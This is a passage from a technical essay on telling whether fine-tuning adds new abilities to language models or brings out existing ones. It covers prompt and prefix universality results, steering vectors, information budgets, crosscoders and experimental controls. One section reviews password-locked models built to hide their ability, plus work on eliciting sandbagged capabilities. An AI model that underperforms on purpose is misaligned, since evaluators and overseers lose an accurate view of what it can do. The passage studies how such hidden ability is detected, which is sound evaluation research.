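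Qiu and colleagues proved the theorem for a transformer they designed by hand to run these programs, assuming exact arithmetic and a simplified form of attention that uses only the highest-scoring positions. It therefore doesn't show that a pretrained language model can run arbitrary programs from its prompt. But to the extent that a model can, its successes are weaker evidence of what it learned. If a prompt spells out a sorting algorithm and the model then sorts, the sorting method came from the prompt, and the model supplied only the ability to follow a procedure. *In-Context Universal Approximation, Compositional Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation* (2026) also treats prompts as programs, and proves that a fixed transformer can combine simple ones into more complex ones.

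### A prompt can be a table

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, proved a similar result for prefixes, which are freely chosen vectors placed before the input. One attention head with suitable fixed weights can approximate any continuous function f if it receives the right prefix. The prefix stores a set of points pₖ together with the value of f at each, and the head outputs approximately

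Σₖ wₖ(x) f(pₖ), where wₖ(x) = exp(λ x·pₖ) / Σⱼ exp(λ x·pⱼ).

The points closest to the input x get the most weight. With enough points and a large enough λ, the weighted average gets arbitrarily close to f(x). The prefix acts as a table of the function's values, and the head interpolates between them.

The inputs must lie on a sphere, and Petrov (2025) explains in his doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation*, that the weights are "constructed rather than trained". The prefix may also have to be impossibly long. For the smallest sphere the theorem covers, in nine dimensions, the length that guarantees an error of at most ε grows as (1/ε)³⁷⁸, so halving ε multiplies that length by more than 10¹¹³. A much shorter prefix may work in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

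These results depend on weights chosen for the purpose, which ordinary training might never produce, but *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves a similar result for an untrained transformer with one attention layer and random weights. With probability one, this transformer has a suitable soft prompt (a prompt of freely chosen vectors in place of words) for approximating any function in a broad class of continuous functions. Each vector again corresponds to a stored input and its value.

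The number of vectors needed depends on how many dimensions the inputs vary in. With n vectors, the error bound shrinks roughly as n^(−2α/(2α+d)), where d is the number of dimensions and α, at most 1, measures the function's smoothness. For α = 1 and d = 10, the exponent is −1/6, so halving the bound takes about 64 times as many vectors. The vectors must also get longer as their number grows.

A random transformer has no learned features. It would still pass the functional elicitation test for every function in Hsu and Lai's class if the test allowed soft prompts of any length and size.

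### Constant vectors in a random network

Steering vectors raise the same difficulty. A steering vector b added to the input of a layer with weights W shifts the inputs to that layer's hidden units by Wb, so it acts much like a change in their biases. But it is less flexible than changing the biases directly, because a vector with 1,536 entries can't set the biases of several thousand units independently.

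Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, studied networks with fixed random weights, where training changes only the biases. They proved that, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs and any positive error, a wide enough random network will very probably have a setting of its biases that makes it approximate the function to within that error. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer whose units output zero below some threshold.

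In the proof, a sufficiently wide random layer contains, by chance, close copies of all the units in some smaller network that already computes the function. Strongly negative biases switch off the other units. The proof requires enormous widths, but Williams and colleagues found that a much narrower network worked in practice. They took one random network with 32,000 hidden units and trained a separate set of biases for each of seven image-classification tasks, six with written characters and one with clothing. On most tasks, it did about as well as a network of the same size with all of its roughly 25 million parameters trained. It did significantly worse only on a set of Japanese characters.

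These results make it harder to distinguish selecting old mechanisms from adding new ones. In the random network that learned to recognise clothing, the biases select among units that were there from the start, so it is true that training only selected existing mechanisms. But training supplied the 32,000 numbers that specify the selection, and without them the network couldn't do the task. The same may be true of a steering vector that selects among a base model's features, so whether it reveals an existing ability depends on how much information the selection required.

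### What a prefix cannot do

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) shows limits on how much prefix-tuning can change in a given pretrained model. Prefix-tuning trains vectors at the first few positions of every layer. Any prompt or soft prompt is equivalent to some prefix of this kind, so the same limits apply to prompts.

In attention, position i gives every position j a score sᵢⱼ and converts the scores into weights that sum to one:

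Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(sᵢᵣ).

A prefix vector at position 0 adds one term, exp(sᵢ₀), to the denominator. For any two tokens j and k of the actual content, the denominator cancels when we divide one weight by the other:

Aᵢⱼ / Aᵢₖ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / exp(sᵢₖ).

The prefix doesn't appear in this ratio. If a position splits its attention 60 to 40 between two words and the prefix takes half of the total, the words get 30 and 20, which is the same ratio. The head's output changes from tᵢ to

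aᵢv + (1 − aᵢ)tᵢ,

where aᵢ is the attention that the prefix receives and v is a constant vector. The prefix can pull the output towards v, and the input affects only how strongly. Fine-tuning can change the scores themselves, so it can make a head attend to different content.

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences in small transformers they had trained on lists of digits. Some had learned only to sort in ascending order. Others had learned four tasks in equal proportion: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to every digit, and adding two to every digit. Counting, which was not among these tasks, means replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs in the list, so 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1.

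| What the model had learned | Target task | Accuracy with a trained prefix | Accuracy with trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending sort | Descending sort | 0% | 85% |
| Four tasks | Each of the four | 90–98% | High |
| Four tasks | Ascending sort, then add one | 93% | Not reported |
| Four tasks | Counting | 0% | 92% |

In the last row, the weight training used a rank-1 LoRA with the same number of trainable parameters as the prefix, so the prefix didn't fail for lack of parameters. Prefixes could select a learned skill or combine two, but they couldn't reverse the order in which a head attended to the digits or teach the model to count.

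This doesn't contradict the 2024 universality theorem. In the theorem's construction, the input tokens retrieve information from a table in the prefix, so their attention to one another never has to change. A pretrained model may not have a head that can do this lookup.

The derivation covers one layer at a time. A prefix can also alter the second layer's attention to the content, because it changes the first layer's output, which the second layer takes as input. In a simplified two-layer model, Petrov and colleagues showed that this can make particular tokens attract or give more attention, but adds no new way for two tokens' contents to jointly determine their attention score. They did not prove a comparable limit for deep models, and most of their experiments used toy problems.

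A constant steering vector is slightly more flexible. Suppose the score is xᵢᵀHxⱼ, where H is a matrix of fixed weights, and the experimenter adds b to every activation just before the attention layer. Ignoring normalisation, the score becomes

xᵢᵀHxⱼ + bᵀHxⱼ + terms that are the same for every j.

The last terms cancel, leaving bᵀHxⱼ. The vector can therefore make every position attend more to a certain kind of token. This fits the earlier experiment, where a constant vector made a model pick up a trigger. Within that layer, the vector can't create a new comparison between two tokens.

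These limits make some successes more informative than the universality theorems suggest. If a short prefix or a single vector brings out a behaviour in a trained model that requires comparing parts of the input, the model could probably already make that comparison.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related conclusion from probability theory. It treats a pretrained model as an ideal statistical predictor and a prompt as evidence about which pretraining task the model faces. Suppose such a predictor has seen only coins that land heads 20% or 80% of the time. A prompt full of heads will raise its predicted probability of heads to nearly 80%, but no sequence of flips will raise it to 95%. Reaching 95% would take a change to the weights. To the extent that real models behave like ideal predictors, success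 with an ordinary text prompt is good evidence that pretraining covered something close to the task.

### When the intervention carries the answer

Some interventions succeed because the fine-tuned model has already computed the answer. Suppose a fine-tuned model can multiply 17 by 24 and its base model can't. By the end of the question, the fine-tuned model's activation already encodes 408. An experimenter copies that activation into the base model, which then outputs 408. This shows that the base model's later layers can turn an encoded number into text, but not that the base model can multiply.

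The experimenter can check by inserting the same activation while the base model reads a different question, such as 31 times 12. If the base model still answers 408, the activation carried the answer. If it answers 372, the activation carried something more general and the base model did the multiplication.

A constant vector can't supply the answer to each question. But steering can supply information specific to a question if the fine-tuned model chooses when to add a vector or which one to add, as in the hybrid that used a reasoning model to decide when to steer.

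### Pathways that the base model never uses

A vector can also produce the right behaviour through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that replacing only part of an activation, such as its component along one direction, can make a model behave as if a feature had changed when the replacement has instead activated a "dormant parallel pathway".

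Suppose a layer's activation consists of three numbers (a, b, c). On every ordinary input, a and c are both 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, while b is always 0. The later layers compute 2b + c, and the model answers "true" if the result is positive, so a has no effect on the answer.

An experimenter suspects that the direction (1, 1, 0) represents truth. To test this, she runs the model on a false statement, which gives the activation (−1, 0, −1), and replaces the component along that direction with the one from a true statement. The activation becomes (0, 1, −1), and the output is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, the same as for a true statement.

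The model normally relies only on c, but the experiment seems to confirm that it uses the direction (1, 1, 0). That direction combines a, which varies with truth but has no effect, with b, which does have an effect but is constant across ordinary inputs. The replacement set b according to a, creating a state that no ordinary input produces.

Steering gives an experimenter even more freedom, because a trained vector can push activations directly along b. Success would show that the later layers respond to b, but not that the base model ever writes to b on its own, or that the fine-tuned model uses the same feature. Fine-tuning may work by making the model start writing to b. In that case, the vector has found the right pathway, but only the later layers' response to b existed before fine-tuning, and the computation that writes to b is new. Researchers can distinguish these cases by checking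 whether the fine-tuned model's activations vary along b without steering.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute how much this should worry researchers. They show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, and they attribute the illusions found in practice to how those experiments trained and evaluated their directions. Rejecting a direction just because part of it has no effect seems too strict, because whenever a layer discards some of its input, most directions can be split into a part that affects the layer's output and a part that doesn't.

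Makelov and colleagues don't reject this kind of experiment, but they ask for further evidence that the model uses the direction. For steering, that evidence could come from the model's activations on ordinary text. If steering works only when it pushes the activations far outside their normal range, the behaviour may depend on a pathway that the base model never uses. The earlier rank-1 LoRA experiment may have this problem, since its directions steered the model only at far above their normal strength.

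### Putting a limit on information

An intervention can't supply more information than it contains, so keeping it small rules out many false successes. One vector per layer in Qwen2.5-1.5B comes to 28 × 1,536 = 43,008 numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 688,128 bits, or about 86 kB. A table of word pairs drawn from a 32,000-word vocabulary needs about 30 bits per entry, so 86 kB could hold almost 23,000 entries. An AIME answer needs about 10 bits, so the vectors could hold more than 68,000 answers.

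These figures are upper limits, because a model can't read its activations as efficiently as a computer reads a file. In the lookup-table experiments described earlier, a single set of constant vectors could hold only about 200 entries. But Williams and colleagues' random network learned to sort images with 32,000 trained numbers per task, fewer than the 43,008 here. One vector per layer is therefore small compared with a fine-tuned model, but the vectors could still contain something substantial.

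Text prompts can carry much less information than soft prompts. With a vocabulary of 32,000, each text token carries at most 15 bits. A soft token with 1,536 entries has 24,576 bits, as many as about 1,600 text tokens. Petrov and colleagues (2023) tried every possible one-token prompt in LLaMA 7B and got 24,426 different completions. When they varied a single soft token instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences without exhausting the possibilities.

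*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) defines elicitation as fine-tuning with a limited amount of information. It estimates upper bounds on the smallest number of trained parameters needed to reach a given score. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 1,600 bits, which is too little to store the answers to 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions (2,000 bits). Because the parameters were chosen at random, their selection carried no information about the task either. Where recovery reached 50%, most of what the model needed must have been in it already, but other cases recovered less.

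However, the number of trained parameters can overstate how much information they contain. If an experimenter trains vectors with 43,008 numbers in total on eight short examples, anyone with the base model, the examples and the training code can reproduce the vectors, and the examples may take only a few thousand bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure of program length accounts for this, since a program can contain the examples instead of the vectors.

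They also used this measure to follow models through training. Pretraining makes strong performance possible, but the programs that reach it often take megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training, less than a kilobyte is enough. On this account, much of what post-training does is shorten the program needed to reach an ability. But a reduction from a gigabyte to a kilobyte means that post-training has put a great deal of information into the weights, so saying that it merely triggers what was already there would be misleading. That description would fit a reduction from a few kilobytes much better.

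### Controls for a false success

A small budget can't rule out a dormant pathway, since a vector that pushes only b in the three-number example takes very few bits to specify. Nor does it show that the base model's training mattered. Other controls address these possibilities:

| Control | What it can rule out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of the same length | Any disturbance of that size produces the behaviour | The chosen vector contains the behaviour |
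| The same search on an untrained network | The search needs no learned features | Pretraining supplied only general language ability |
| The same search on an early checkpoint | General language ability is enough | The feature is there but harder to reach |
| Test inputs with keys absent from training | The intervention is a table of answers | The intervention contains a general rule |
| Activations on ordinary text | The vector creates a state the base model never reaches | The fine-tuned model uses a different feature |

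Random vectors are a necessary control, but a steering vector can easily outperform them. In 1,536 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine similarity of only about 0.03, so a random vector will rarely point towards any particular feature. A stricter control would use differences between the model's real activations on unrelated topics, scaled to the same length as the steering vector. The model does use these directions, so comparing against them tests whether the steering vector's particular direction matters.

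*Probing via Prompting* (2022) trained prefixes that made GPT-2 label properties of text, as an alternative to fitting a separate classifier to its activations. On the pretrained model, the prefixes did as well as the classifiers or better. On a randomly initialised GPT-2, they did barely better than always choosing the most common label, so most of their success on the pretrained model depended on its training. But the score on the random model was still much higher than chance, which suggests that the prefix had learned from its training examples which label was most common. A researcher who measured recovery against chance would have credited the model with this knowledge.

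An untrained network is also a weak control. It can't write a sentence, so almost any intervention that makes a pretrained model do something useful will fail on it. An early checkpoint can already produce text, so a difference between early and late checkpoints is better evidence about the specific ability. In the earlier experiment with OLMo, constant vectors produced most of the scripts only at the later checkpoint. The closest control would be a model of the same size and general quality whose pretraining data excluded examples of the ability, but training one is expensive.

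Held-out inputs must also play no part in the experimenter's choices, including the layer and strength of the vector. If the test has only 30 problems, trying all 280 combinations of 28 layers and 10 strengths can produce an impressive score by chance, even though picking the best one adds only about 8 bits, which is negligible next to 86 kB.

### Can any threshold avoid being arbitrary?

No single number of bits separates revealing an ability from supplying one. The length of a program depends partly on the programming language, which matters when the programs are only a few thousand bits long. There is also no general way to compute the shortest program, so researchers can only report the shortest they have found, and further searching may bring a behaviour below a given threshold.

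Some reference points for judging an intervention's size are less arbitrary than a round number. One is the size of the answer key, since a smaller intervention can't have stored all the answers. Another is the amount of instructions an untrained network would need to reach the same performance. If a task takes 10 MB of instructions with an untrained network and 1 kB with the base model, pretraining supplied nearly everything the task required. If it takes 10 MB and 8 MB, the intervention supplied most of it. Some cases fall in between, and the comparison depends on the score that counts as success.

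Plotting recovery against the budget would avoid choosing a threshold in advance. If, for example, recovery reaches 80% at 200 bytes and stays there up to 100 kB, any budget in that range leads to the same conclusion. If recovery instead rises steadily with every doubling of the budget, any cut-off is arbitrary. *Bits That Count* (2026) offers some hope that real cases fall into distinct groups. It measures how much generalisable information a model learns during training, and finds different patterns when training elicits an existing capability than when it teaches a new one. In many elicitation cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large fraction of the model's maximum performance.

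However, even a very small budget can contain something new. Picking one city out of 10,000 takes about 13 bits, so almost any threshold would class the ability to answer questions about "City 12345" as not new. But the base model could not have contained the link between this codename and Tokyo, so the link is new on the strict reading of the criterion.

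## When does failed elicitation fail to show that the feature is new?

A failed elicitation is only as informative as the search behind it. Gröger and colleagues ran two searches on the same 18 models and nine behaviours. In the first, they extracted vectors in three ways: the difference of means, the main direction along which the same differences vary, and the in-context task vector. They added each vector at either the best single layer or every layer, and used 200 instructions to choose among five strengths. In the second, they trained a shift adapter (one constant vector per layer) on 400 examples. They scored both methods on another 800 instructions, but also used those 800 to pick the best extracted vector, which gives extraction an advantage.

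| Behaviour | Best extracted vector | Shift adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet points | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| French | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| Pirate | −0.05 | 0.29 |
| Grumpy critic | −0.06 | 0.19 |
| Copying the input | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| Returning the last word | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Conditional echo | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Invented cipher | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Invented lookup table | 0.04 | 0.86 |

For the first four rows, zero is the unsteered model's score. The other rows give the share of exactly correct answers.

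The models could already produce the first seven behaviours. Suppose an experimenter counts an extracted vector as successful if it reaches half the shift adapter's score. Of those seven behaviours, only bullet points pass, so the experimenter would wrongly class the other six as new.

Part of the explanation is how accurately a vector has to point. When the researchers rotated trained vectors, the vectors typically kept half of their gain up to a rotation of 50 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.64). But when they rotated one trait's vector towards another's, it lost half of its gain after 26 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.90). An extracted vector that picks up some of a neighbouring trait can therefore fail even if it points roughly the right way.

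The range of steering vectors that elicit a behaviour also seems to be narrower in base models. In OLMo-2-7B, Gröger and colleagues trained three vectors for each of ten behaviours and tested combinations of the three. The share of combinations that kept at least half of the best score was 17% at the end of general pretraining, 40% in the finished base model and 78% after supervised fine-tuning. A search method that works well in a chat model may therefore miss the same behaviour in its base model, though this evidence comes from only one model.

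### Predicting when an extracted vector will fail

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* looked for warning signs of unreliable steering in the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each question, the study subtracted the activation for the answer that doesn't match the behaviour from the activation for the answer that does. The steering vector is the average of these differences.

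The first predictor is how well the individual differences agree with their average. Suppose one question gives the difference (1, 0.2) and another gives (−1, 0.2). Their average is (0, 0.2), so most of what distinguished the two answers has cancelled out. The second predictor is how far apart the two groups of activations lie along the steering direction compared with their spread:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((v₊ + v₋)/2),

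where m₊ and m₋ are the two groups' means and v₊ and v₋ their variances. If the means are 2 apart, d′ is 2 when both variances are 1, but only 0.5 when both are 16. Higher values of either predictor went with larger steering effects and with fewer questions on which steering backfired.

Collecting more examples would not have helped much. For most question sets, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs. The thesis concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. Its experiments used one chat model, so the link is unproven for base models. Still, an experimenter can compute both numbers in a base model before steering it. If they are low, the failure of an extracted vector is little evidence about whether the feature is there.

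Some behaviours need several directions at once. Suppose a later layer triggers a behaviour only if a + b is above 1.5, where a and b are two features that are normally zero. A vector that raises only one of them to 1 doesn't trigger the behaviour, but adding the vectors for both does. An experimenter who tests the features one at a time would therefore see only failures. Training can find the combination, but if it goes badly, the result is as ambiguous as the low recovery for distilled reasoning models.

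### Layer, strength and timing

Experimenters often steer at the middle layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. It compares two ways of reading an answer from a layer's activations. One is the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer directly to the activations, and the other is a small trained network. The tasks had one-word answers, such as the day after Wednesday or the country whose capital is Paris.

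At layer 15 of the 26 layers in Gemma 2 2B, the trained network recovered more than 70% of the answers in every family of tasks, while the logit lens recovered none. A difference of means had no effect at the middle layer but could redirect completions from London to Paris at layer 22. Someone who tried only the middle layer might have concluded that the model couldn't use the concept.

Across 24 pairs of concepts in five models, the best logit-lens accuracy at any layer had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Logit-lens accuracy is therefore useful for choosing a layer to steer. But a vector added close to the output may succeed just by making the answer word more likely, which shows less about the feature than success with a vector that later layers have to process.

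Steering can also fail because the vector is applied at the wrong strength. When Gröger and colleagues rescaled their trained vectors, 90% of the gain typically survived between 0.80 and 1.34 times the original strength, and half of it between 0.61 and 1.86 times. An experimenter who tried strengths of 1, 10 and 100 could easily miss such a range. Repeated doubling would land in the wider range but could still miss the narrower one. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) therefore tunes every vector separately. It tries whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers, then searches in steps of 0.1 around the best one. It rejects settings that make the text too incoherent, because the search would otherwise favour strengths that express the trait but ruin the answer.

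An intervention can also fail because it is applied at the wrong time. Gröger and colleagues tested trained LoRAs on six tasks, switching them on for only part of the text. A LoRA active only while the model processed the input kept 83% of its gain, compared with 12% for one active only while the model generated the answer. On tasks like these, a vector added only to the answer could fail because of its timing alone. The proportions may well differ for long mathematical solutions, where many choices occur during generation.

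### Formats and scores

A base model may fail because it doesn't process the prompt as a conversation. For example, the base version of Gemma 2 9B repeated instructions or wrote nonsense when prompted in the chat format. Chat formats mark the start and end of each turn with template tokens, which are rare or absent in ordinary text. Minder and colleagues used an improved method to class features as specific to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, and found that 40% of these features were active mainly on template tokens.

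They also replaced the chat model's activations with the base model's at every token except the template tokens, then ran the chat model's later layers. This brought the predictions at least as close to the chat model's as adding the more chat-specific half of 3,176 features did. Much of what looks new in a chat model may therefore depend on how it handles a few formatting tokens. An experimenter should repeat a failed test in a format the base model knows from pretraining, such as an interview transcript or a list of questions and answers.

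The scoring can also miss a successful elicitation. The 2024 refusal experiment counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a stock phrase, so a base model that replied "No, someone could get hurt" would have been scored as complying.

Whether steering appears to fail can depend on how the answers are scored. Gröger and colleagues trained shift adapters on 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B and scored the same adapters in two ways. A language model judged whether the answers expressed the concept, stayed relevant and read fluently, and gave them an average of 0.867 on a scale from 0 to 2. Word overlap with reference answers rose by only 0.064 over the unsteered model, on a scale with a maximum of 1, so a researcher who looked only at overlap could have reported that steering barely worked. Training at a higher learning rate moved the two scores in opposite directions, raising the judge's score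 from 0.851 to 0.867 while the overlap gain fell from 0.090 to 0.064.

### Features that fine-tuning re-encoded

Suppose a base model represents false statements along the direction (1, 0), and its later layers respond only to the first number. Fine-tuning moves the feature to (0, 1) and adjusts the later layers to match. Steering the base model with the fine-tuned model's vector, (0, 1), therefore has no effect. The base model already computes and uses the feature, but a test that relies on the transferred vector would class it as new.

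Steering more strongly doesn't reliably solve this. If fine-tuning rotated the feature's direction by 60 degrees, a vector of length 1 taken from the fine-tuned model moves the base model's activations by only 0.5 along the old direction. Doubling the vector's length raises this to 1, but it also moves the activations by 1.73 in a direction unrelated to the feature, which may make the text incoherent.

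Re-encoding could explain why activations that carry a fact often fail when researchers move them from a fine-tuned model to its base model. It may also explain why Sinii and colleagues found that mathematics vectors from instruction-tuned models worked much less well in the base models than the base models' own vectors.

The simplest remedy is to extract or train the vector in the base model. Another is to run both models on ordinary text, fit a linear map from the fine-tuned activations to the base ones, and use the map to translate the vector. The text should not contain examples of the behaviour, because the map has many parameters and could otherwise learn part of what the experiment is meant to test.

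### Testing the test on known answers

An experimenter can estimate how often a method misses an ability by testing the method on models known to have the ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training each one to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explanations of faulty code.

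Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations usually restored most of the ability. One demonstration was often enough for tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Fine-tuning fell short when the task was to explain faulty code or when a weaker model had written the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning often worked, but only if the locked model sometimes gave answers worth rewarding. It did worse on mathematics, where the model that the locked model imitated was very poor. So when a model almost never succeeds at the start, the failure of reinforcement learning is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

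Steering does less well on this kind of control. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that simply adding a vector often fails to elicit an ability known to be present.

Locked models are an imperfect stand-in for base models. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their training made the hidden ability unusually prominent, so an ability the model wasn't deliberately trained on could be harder to recover. In small models they trained from scratch to be locked, recovery took two to four times as many demonstrations as in models locked by later fine-tuning. But a locked model has also learned to suppress the ability, which an ordinary base model has not, so a vector that can't undo the lock might still work in a base model. A more natural control is a behaviour that a short prompt already brings out in the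 same base model. If the steering method can't reproduce that behaviour, its failure to produce others is weak evidence that fine-tuning created them.

Invented facts and rules provide the opposite control. No base model can contain an arbitrary lookup table, so a test that classes the table as old has let the intervention supply it. Gröger and colleagues' experiment includes both kinds of control:

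| Method | Four traits | Three transformations | Two invented rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best extracted vector | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Shift adapter | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

The extracted vectors did no better on behaviours the models already had than on rules the models could not have known, so they were close to useless here as a test of novelty. The shift adapters missed existing behaviours far less often, but they also learned the invented rules, which made those rules look as if the models already had them. Testing on keys absent from training corrects this error for the lookup table.

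Both of the method's error rates affect how likely it is that a feature it fails to elicit is new. Suppose a researcher tests 100 old features and 100 new ones, and the method wrongly elicits 10 of the new ones. If it also elicits 90 of the old features, it fails 100 times, and 90 of those failures correctly identify a new feature. If it elicits only 25 of the old ones, it fails 165 times, and only 90 of those failures (55%) are correct. In practice nobody knows how many of the tested features are new, so the same failure rate can support quite different conclusions.

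### How a crosscoder finds chat-only features

Inspecting the activations offers a check that doesn't depend on finding a good vector. Leaving out a constant term, the crosscoder that Minder and colleagues studied uses a shared list of entries to approximate the two models' activations at one layer as

base activation ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ bⱼ and chat activation ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ cⱼ,

where fⱼ is the strength of entry j on the current text, and bⱼ and cⱼ are its directions in the base and chat models. If bⱼ has almost no length, the entry looks chat-only. One such entry responds strongly to "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?".

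The standard crosscoder adds a penalty proportional to fⱼ(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖), and this produces two kinds of false chat-only entry. The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in a text, and its true direction has length 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. For a true length s, training chooses the length d that minimises

(s − d)² + 0.8d,

where 0.8 is the weight of the penalty. The minimum is at d = s − 0.4, or at zero if s is below 0.4. The chat direction therefore gets a length of 0.6 and the base direction disappears, although the concept is present in both models.

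The second is latent decoupling. Suppose a concept is equally strong in both models, with directions of length 1. A single shared entry has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Two separate entries, one with only a base direction and one with only a chat direction, have the same total penalty. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared entry, so one concept can appear as a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

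Latent scaling is a check for false entries. For each entry, it finds the multiplier β that makes β fⱼ cⱼ best fit the base activations, does the same for the chat activations, and divides the first multiplier by the second. A ratio near zero means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means both models have it equally.

To identify the cause of a false entry, the researchers applied the same calculation to the parts the crosscoder had and had not reconstructed. In the shrinkage example, the crosscoder leaves 0.3 of the concept unexplained in the base model and 0.4 in the chat model, a ratio of 0.75. The researchers accepted an entry as chat-specific only if the ratio was below 0.2 for the unexplained part and below 0.5 for the reconstructed part.

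The improved crosscoder limits the number of active entries instead of penalising length. A separated pair takes up two places under that limit while a shared entry takes up one, so training favours sharing. Most of the crosscoder's chat-only entries passed both checks.

The researchers added crosscoder entries to the base model's activations, then ran the chat model's later layers on the result. They split the improved crosscoder's top 3,176 entries into a more chat-specific half and a less chat-specific half. Over the first nine tokens, the more chat-specific half removed 50% of the difference from the chat model's predictions, while the other half removed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, entries with the shortest base directions did no better than the rest, or did worse.

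Inspecting a crosscoder's entries can also miss features. Over whole responses, the part of the activations that each crosscoder failed to reconstruct carried at least as much of the difference between the models as its entries did, so a model can have a feature that isn't among the entries. The researchers also looked mainly at the middle layers of small models, so they would have missed a feature that a base model computes elsewhere.

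Simple classifiers can also miss information that the base model represents. When Gröger and colleagues tested the rule based on a list's first letter, a classifier predicted the answer perfectly from the base model's activations at the first token. At the last token, it was right only 12% to 30% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing. Testing only the last token would have wrongly suggested that the model didn't represent the letter.

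### Reading the two verdicts together

Inspection mainly tests whether the base model computes a feature, and steering tests whether it can use one. Disagreement between them is therefore often informative:

| Inspection of the base model | Elicitation | Most likely reading | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the feature | Succeeds | The feature predates fine-tuning | Whether removing it stops the elicited behaviour |
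| Finds the feature | Fails | The model computes the feature but doesn't use it, or the search was weak | Other layers, strengths and trained vectors |
| Doesn't find it | Succeeds | The model can use the feature but doesn't produce it, or it behaves the same way by another route | Activity along the feature's direction during the elicited behaviour |
| Doesn't find it | Fails | The feature is new | Whether one cause could explain both failures |

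The backtracking direction in Llama 3.1 8B belongs in the second row. The base model computes it, but adding it doesn't make the base model backtrack. Since that experiment used extracted vectors, a better search could still move the case to the first row. Billa's results show how this can happen. The concepts that the trained network found in the middle of Gemma 2 2B responded to steering only in later layers.

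Billa's further claim that no steering method can work where even the trained network can't find the concept is too strong. The network may have searched in the wrong place, and a vector can supply an activation that the model never produces by itself, as in the third row. This row also includes false successes, in which the vector itself supplies the information, and entries wrongly labeled chat-only, which latent scaling would have caught.

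Two negative results are stronger evidence than one only if they could have gone wrong for different reasons. If an experimenter inspects and steers a base model on the same chat-formatted prompts, the unfamiliar format can cause both failures. A positive result from a larger intervention also helps, because it shows that the task is learnable and the scoring works. The vowel-counting rule nearly meets these conditions, since a linear classifier and constant vectors both failed on it while a rank-64 LoRA did better than chance. Fine-tuning seems to have added something there, although a nonlinear classifier might still have found the vowel count in the base model.
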